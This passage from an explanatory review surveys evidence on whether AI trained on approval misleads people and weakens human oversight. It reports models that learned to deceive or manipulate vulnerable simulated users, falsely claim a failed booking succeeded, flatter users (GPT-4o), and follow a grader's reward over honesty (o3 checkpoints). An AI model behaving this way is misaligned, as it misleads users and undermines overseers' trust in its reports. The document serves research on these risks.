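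The faults also happen to resemble the situation that worries Christiano. Training improved persuasion when neither the model nor the evaluator could determine the answer, and accuracy when both had the text. That would fit step 1, but the support is weak because it comes from one pair of experiments that differed in several ways at once.

### Finding the gullible users

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but users often describe themselves in conversation before they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from that. Carroll also helped re-examine Wen and colleagues' paper, so his criticism of that experiment did not come from doubting the danger.

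They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, and trained it repeatedly on conversations that simulated users had rated highly or poorly. Other language models played the users. There were four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, the model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
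- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking task is a simple case of partial observation, because the user could not see that the tool had failed. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

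At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

This makes the problem easy to miss. If 2 per cent of conversations involve such users, an auditor who reads 30 at random has a 55 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Reading 200 would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent, but the auditor would still have to recognise the harm. Standard tests may miss the behaviour however long they are, because they don't contain the cues that trigger it. The model trained with 2 per cent gullible users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy.

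Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the mix, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that it had booked the ticket and more often steered users away from booking, which was a subtler lie. This matches Christiano's expectation that a repair may teach a system to avoid only the kinds of cheating that people detect.

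The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many real users behave this way or how far a chatbot could influence them. Williams and colleagues considered the setting with undecided users unrealistic, because the harmful choice always led to a good experience. The result for 2 per cent of users is more useful because it assumes that only a small minority reward harmful answers.

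### Sales, votes and likes

A company may also train a model on whether it wins customers, rather than on whether they approve of its answers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated three such markets. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the facts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, who each compared two messages and chose one. Training then favoured the message that most of them chose.

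In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after that training, as judged by another AI model.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Invented figures in speeches | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
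| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, but most of the changes were small. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which look much larger. They report 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts, while Llama's rate fell. They also report that a 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent increased the share of misleading pitches by 5.7 per cent, from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent.

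The choice of audience also affected the results. When El and Zou replaced the characters' life stories with a few facts such as age and income, the models again won more often. Misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but invented figures in speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

In one check with real people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). This closely matched the simulated result, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. The check doesn't show that deception caused the gain, because participants said only which description would make them more likely to buy, and very few pitches were misleading.

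The detectors were also crude. The one for disinformation flagged any number that wasn't in the source, so it would catch harmless additions and miss false claims without numbers. Counting populist language as a failure is partly a political judgement. The experiment modestly supports step 3, because training to win an audience somewhat increased several kinds of misleading content despite instructions to be truthful. It provides less evidence about step 2, since it included no firms or parties that grew at the expense of more honest rivals.

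### The grader or the user

Christiano and Ngo left open whether a system trained on ratings would learn to do what people ask or what the person rating it would reward. The two usually lead to the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour.

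Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then received the same task. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader rather than its developers.

The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model might suspect it was being tested. In one example, a model sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

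Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that contained no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
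|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was either very honest or very dishonest, depending on which it believed the grader rewarded. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen it nearly always keep its word.

The promise task compares only two versions, but Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in a wider set of tests. They gave the models false beliefs about trivial matters of programming style, such as whether the grader preferred double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve a grader.

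Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points in a version trained to exploit flawed tests.

These results support Christiano's side of the disagreement, at least for reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores. They don't show that a model will mislead people, because no human judged the work and the researchers supplied the model's beliefs about the grader. The documents may also have affected behaviour in other ways. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading them, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty.

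The o3 versions differed from the product OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. It might have made the model care more about what its developers wanted, or taught it only that graders reward good behaviour. The model would behave well on ordinary tests in both cases, and the difference would show only if it came to believe that a grader wanted something else.

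## Experiments on people who rely on AI

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating industrial plants and aircraft can leave people unprepared to take over when the machines fail. The person who used to do the routine work becomes a supervisor and loses the practice that work provided. As the machine improves, the supervisor gets even less practice, and the failures that remain are often the hardest to handle.

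Christiano expected step 4 to hold even if people reasoned as well as ever. Bainbridge's argument implies that their reasoning would also get worse, so they would fall behind sooner. Researchers have begun to look for such a decline, and have also studied how people stop using skills they still have and how easily AI changes people's minds.

### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. More than half had programmed for at least seven years. Everyone had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding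 bugs.

The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a person most needs to check AI-written code. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

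Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
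| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 69 per cent, about the same as people without AI. So an assistant may not harm people who use it to understand the work. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener or quicker learners. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score.

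People without the assistant ran into more errors, typically three, compared with one for those who had it, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped them learn. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators losing a skill they already had, whereas the programmers who used the assistant were failing to gain one. Deskilling (the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task) would take longer to appear than an hour-long experiment allows. A failure to learn still matters for step 4, because today's beginners would supervise AI later.

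In an earlier trial of the experiment, about 35 per cent of the people whom Shen and Tamkin had told not to use AI used it anyway. In a second trial with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The participants were online workers with good reason to finish quickly. Many employees are in the same position, and may skip practice when work is due even if they know it is valuable.

*PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their use of AI, describes an experiment with a similar result in high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 solved more problems than a control group, but did worse than that group once the researchers took it away. A teacher who looked only at the finished exercises would have thought the students with GPT-4 were learning more.

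### Essays and brain activity

The best-known experiment on this subject is weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had three groups of 18 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each group kept to its method for three sessions. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, to estimate how strongly different parts of the brain were working together. They reported the weakest connections among ChatGPT users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

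Most of this isn't evidence of a lost ability, since someone who wrote less of an essay will naturally remember less of it. A fourth session, for which 18 people returned, is more relevant because the former ChatGPT users among them wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues found reduced connectivity in two frequency bands among these writers and took this as a sign that the writers were still not fully engaged. They called the lasting harm "cognitive debt".

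*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data and did not explain clearly how they had corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. Their results and discussion sections also contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. No group in that session wrote on a familiar topic with its usual tool, so practice with the topic could explain some of the changes.

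Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna told *Scientific American* ("Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?") that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can come from deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Stanković and colleagues point out that people who used a search engine could quote their own essays just as well as people who used no tools. If handing over any part of a task built up a debt, the search engine users should have shown some of it. The experiment is a reason to run a larger one that tests what people can still do, but until someone runs it, there is little added support for the case for absolute loss.

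### Taking the machine's answer

People can also keep an ability without using it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) describe a broader habit they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with almost no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning.

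Three experiments with 1,372 people used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone and another 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and confidently defend the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

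People consulted the chatbot on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed it 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer without it. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If this access affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. That is still a large effect for questions a careful adult can check with simple arithmetic.

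Relying on the chatbot was still reasonable. If it were right half the time, people with access to it would get about 51 per cent of the questions right, more than those working alone. On these figures, they would do slightly better even if the chatbot were right only 37 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But people did not distinguish well between good and bad answers, and the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, more than their accuracy justified.

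The pattern persisted under time pressure in the second experiment. It also persisted in the third, where participants were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each question, though the incentives and feedback may have weakened it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which also persisted when people had an incentive to be accurate and the advice was wrong. People who no longer notice when they don't know something have less reason to check an answer or ask for a second opinion.

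These experiments measure behaviour while the AI is present, so they don't show whether people's reasoning has deteriorated. They bear on step 4 because a society could keep all its skilled evaluators and still get little independent judgement from them. However, the researchers had to instruct the chatbot to make its mistakes. In ordinary use, the harm from surrender depends on how often the system is wrong and whether anything later reveals the error.

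### Checks that miss the fault

This problem is harder when an agent carries out a whole task, because the person supervising it has to judge work they haven't followed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two contained a fault that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that a program could pass the checks and still be wrong.

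Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the program was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done some checking of their own in nearly every case, so laziness explains little of this.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
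| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults in other ways. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The most common failure was to make only general checks, which made people feel they had checked without testing anything likely to be wrong.

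Visible failures seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a program that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that one success may be enough to restore people's trust. But participants caught about 39 per cent of silent faults before they had seen any failure in a round. If their alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9 per cent. Only six people contributed to the 9 per cent figure, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so chance or the choice of tasks may explain part of it. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

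Feedback had a more encouraging effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their programs were correct, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28 per cent to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the faults more often. Practice may also have helped, and one participant said the results made them suspect the questions might be a trap. Outside a laboratory, people are rarely told so promptly which faults they missed, and for the goals that concern Christiano they might never be told.

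Skill in Python mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern makes Shen and Tamkin's result more worrying. If people learn less programming because an assistant does it for them, years of using agents may not teach them the skills they need to supervise one.

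### Defending a choice they never made

RLHF depends on people who compare two answers and say which is better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly such raters hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, they were shown the answer they had picked on a new page and asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected instead.

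Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page displayed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness", and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

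However, Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater's explanation explicitly mentioned it, which left out people who noticed but did not object. About 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a later questionnaire. Some may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button. Participants also saw the rejected answer by itself, so they could not compare the two again. In earlier research on moral attitudes, people detected a third to a half of the swaps, which suggests that they defend views they care about better than their opinions of unfamiliar text.

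Wu also swapped labels at random in a public collection of ratings and trained reward models on the altered data. Swapping a sixth of the labels halved how strongly a small reward model separated better answers from worse ones, while a larger model needed about a third of the labels swapped to show the same effect. Developers might easily miss the damage, since swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered the usual accuracy score by less than one percentage point.

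The experiment on people casts doubt on the value of asking raters to explain themselves. A developer who wanted to know whether people had good reasons for preferring an answer could collect fluent explanations for the opposite choice. This makes it harder to repair a proxy by asking evaluators what they really wanted, as step 4 requires. The experiment doesn't establish that real ratings misrecord people's choices, because an ordinary training system would have stored each rater's original choice, before the swap took place.

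### Persuasion by AI

An AI might also change evaluators' opinions about the world. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, winners of a persuasion tournament and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

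The AI's advantage in persuasion came largely from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length, so the result can be explained without any special insight into people's weaknesses. Nor does it show that people judged badly, since changing their minds was reasonable if the information was true and relevant. To measure a loss of judgement, researchers would need to test whether AI persuades people of false claims as effectively as of true ones.

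Christiano's argument depends more on influence that builds up slowly without anyone noticing. Persuading someone in one conversation doesn't show that AI can have this kind of influence. Opinions might drift back after each conversation, or small changes might add up over months.

Step 3, though, only requires an AI to make its work look better than it is, not to change anyone's political opinions. People judging a program or a financial report usually have no settled view to defend, and the AI supplies much of the evidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the silent faults went unnoticed without any attempt at persuasion. A system that learned from approval would also have little incentive to argue with its users when it could agree with them. People could therefore gradually lose influence through reports they can't check and decisions they stop making for themselves, even if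 no one argues them out of their opinions.

### Years instead of hours

Bainbridge's operators lost their skills over years, while most of these experiments lasted an afternoon. Kosmyna and colleagues spread their sessions over four months, which is still short compared with a career. A short experiment can exaggerate the harm if people have not yet learned to use a tool well, or hide it if their old knowledge has not yet faded. Records of doctors' performance after their clinics adopted AI cover a longer period but lack the control of an experiment.

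Longer records of learning suggest that AI may help or hinder it, depending on how people use it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that did not enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the lists of entrants to two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise people in person. The patterns are consistent with programmers qualifying if they use AI to support their practice, but not if they use it to replace practice. Two people could therefore submit equally good work online and have very different skills. But people choose how to practise, and the most committed may both use AI well and succeed for other reasons.

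*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students across a large population retained less mathematics as generative AI spread, and that no such decline followed calculators or search engines. It attributes the difference to students handing AI the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. The decline varied with age and supervision, which suggests that the technology doesn't make it inevitable.

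People may adapt by learning which tasks a system does badly, as drivers learn where their satellite navigation goes wrong. Employers may also set aside time for unaided practice. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved within an hour once they saw their mistakes. But if a system improves every few months, these lessons can go out of date, and the remaining errors may be harder to see. Adaptation is therefore most likely where people discover mistakes quickly, and least likely for the slow, hard-to-measure outcomes in Christiano's argument.

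None of these experiments tested how easily people could recover a lost skill. If a few weeks of practice would restore it, a society that noticed the loss could reverse it fairly easily. But if each generation learns the skill mainly from the one before, there might be nobody left to teach it. An experiment could start to separate these possibilities by following people for several years, taking AI away from a random group at intervals, and measuring how long they take to return to their former standard. It would have to include whole workplaces as well as individuals, because a programmer who forgets something today can usually still ask a colleague who remembers it.

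## Records of chat assistants and ranked feeds

Most of the experiments on step 3 used simulated users, small groups of raters, or graders that researchers invented. Chat assistants and social media feeds have hundreds of millions of real users, and companies have tuned both to measures of approval or attention. Records of these products are worse than experiments at separating causes, but they can show whether real people reward misleading behaviour and what a company does once somebody notices it.

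### Flattery over a weekend

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

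OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, explained briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company also thought the thumbs data probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The thumbs data is the main suspected cause, but this is unproven because neither post includes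 a test that separates the effects of the changes.

Before release, automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The only warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model to get a feel for it. Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the test results over their impression, which it later called the wrong decision.

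Approval probably helped cause this fault and was also one of the measures that failed to detect it, much as predicted in step 3. Yet people noticed the fault within days, and user feedback helped alert OpenAI. So the public seems to have rewarded flattery in single answers but objected to it overall. This may be because a person rating an answer sees only that answer, which may be pleasant to read, while someone who uses the model all weekend or compares answers with other users finds out that it praises everything.

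Christiano and his critics can therefore both cite the case. The formal measures failed, but human judgement worked, first among the testers and then among the users. It may not work as well for other faults, because excessive praise is unusually easy to spot. If an assistant falsely claims to have booked a ticket, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the user has no reason to object until they reach the station. A gradual change would also have been harder to catch. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if each had made it slightly more flattering, no single update would have stood out.

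OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. If the company keeps this promise, it will put people's judgement above the metric, which is the opposite of what step 4 predicts. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This replaces a faster proxy with a slower one, as the employer in Christiano's example does by starting to count whatever looks bad a month later.

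### A million and a half conversations

A small, steady share of misleading conversations might go unnoticed, unlike a model that changes overnight. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined almost 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how many could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper describes Christiano's argument as a case of distorted beliefs and value judgements.

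To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a wrong statistic was a mild risk to the user's beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot was a severe one. For actions, a user who asked whether to send a message now was a mild case, and one who handed over decisions in many areas of life was a severe case. Anthropic published the approximate rates:

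| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that posed a severe risk to someone's beliefs. The rates also depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Step 1 would suggest roughly this pattern, because people can quickly check whether a program runs but not whether a partner is manipulative. Part of the difference follows from the definitions, though, because a request to fix a program rarely involves a value judgement.

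These figures measure risk, and a risky conversation may do no harm. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may send it and be glad they did. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 1 conversation in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

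Claude seldom made things up in the conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs. It more often agreed too readily with what users already suspected, usually at their request.

The ratings bear most directly on step 3. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, often because the user had expressed regret. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation above average. People who don't realise an AI has misled them have no reason to complain, so their approval can't reveal the problem. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would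 have rated a more careful answer.

High ratings matter more if developers train on them, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, chosen because they were likely to lead a model to take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common this behaviour was. The reward model seems to avoid most of the bias in raw approval ratings but do little to reduce the behaviour.

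In the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. People were discussing more personal topics by then, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change of subject can't fully explain the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it could also come from a change in who rates conversations. As models make fewer plain mistakes, users have fewer to report, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, and these figures don't rule that out.

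All the rates depend on a model's reading of each conversation. As a check, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time, though coming within one level is a lenient test on a scale with only four. If the model mistook one in ten moderate risks to beliefs for severe ones, those mistakes would account for about half of the severe rate in the table. Screening errors would lower the rates instead. In a separate check, the small model that did the screening discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe.

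More labels from the same kind of rater would not fix another problem, which is that Claude was judging Claude. An answer that misleads a user because it sounds balanced may mislead the classifier too. The person who checked the ratings had the same transcript and could not find out whether a user's partner was in fact manipulative. The method is therefore better at finding crude flattery than at finding the subtle errors that concern Christiano. It is more useful for comparing topics than for estimating how often people form false beliefs.

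### Thirty points for a comment

Social media feeds have a longer record than chat assistants. In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used the company's internal documents to report what happened next.

The change was meant to fix the feed. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends, and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it. The documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, and nobody at the company knew why.

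To measure how "meaningful" interactions were, Facebook gave one point to a like, five to a reaction such as an angry face, and 30 to a substantial comment, then adjusted the scores for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, 40 substantial comments from people arguing scored higher than 1,000 likes.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were the ones spreading. One, a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, had 16,000 comments, many attacking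 BuzzFeed for writing it. A Polish political party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents, but that "you use what works".

In this case, publishers and parties learned what scored well and produced more of it without having to deceive the evaluator, and many people could see the result. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported figures from NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, which showed divisive topics doing well and "angry" reactions dominating many pages. Nieman Lab added that such material might have risen anyway, and Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

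Facebook's staff also proposed changes. In April 2019, one data scientist suggested limiting the spread of posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. Colleagues later focused on the part of the ranking formula that promoted a post if people further down the chain were likely to comment on it or share it. Weakening that part for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the team asked to extend the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to a staff member's memo. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests that gave such signals less weight for political posts.

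Facebook adopted MSI to fix the feed, then used it to decide which further fixes were acceptable. The documents are one-sided, since reporters selected them and many came from staff whose job was to find faults. Still, they suggest that the obstacle was not a failure of judgement. People inside and outside the company had identified the problem within a year, and a partial repair took about another 18 months. This fits Clarke's point about short-term incentives better than it fits step 4. OpenAI moved much faster, but the problem was obvious to ordinary users, and the company had an earlier version ready to restore.

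### Experiments on feeds

A feed that rewards anger may not change what people think. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some users of Facebook and Instagram to a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reported that these people spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Related experiments removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and also found no effect on attitudes.

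A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways, and some of the differences may cancel out. Later researchers looked more closely at which posts a ranking favours. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* suggests how this might sustain itself on Twitter, now X. People reply to posts that offend them, the system counts the replies as engagement, and it shows them more similar posts. That explanation fits the data, but nobody has yet tested it by experiment.

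In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. For a week, the extension changed only these posts, moving them down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as three years of the long-term change in American attitudes.

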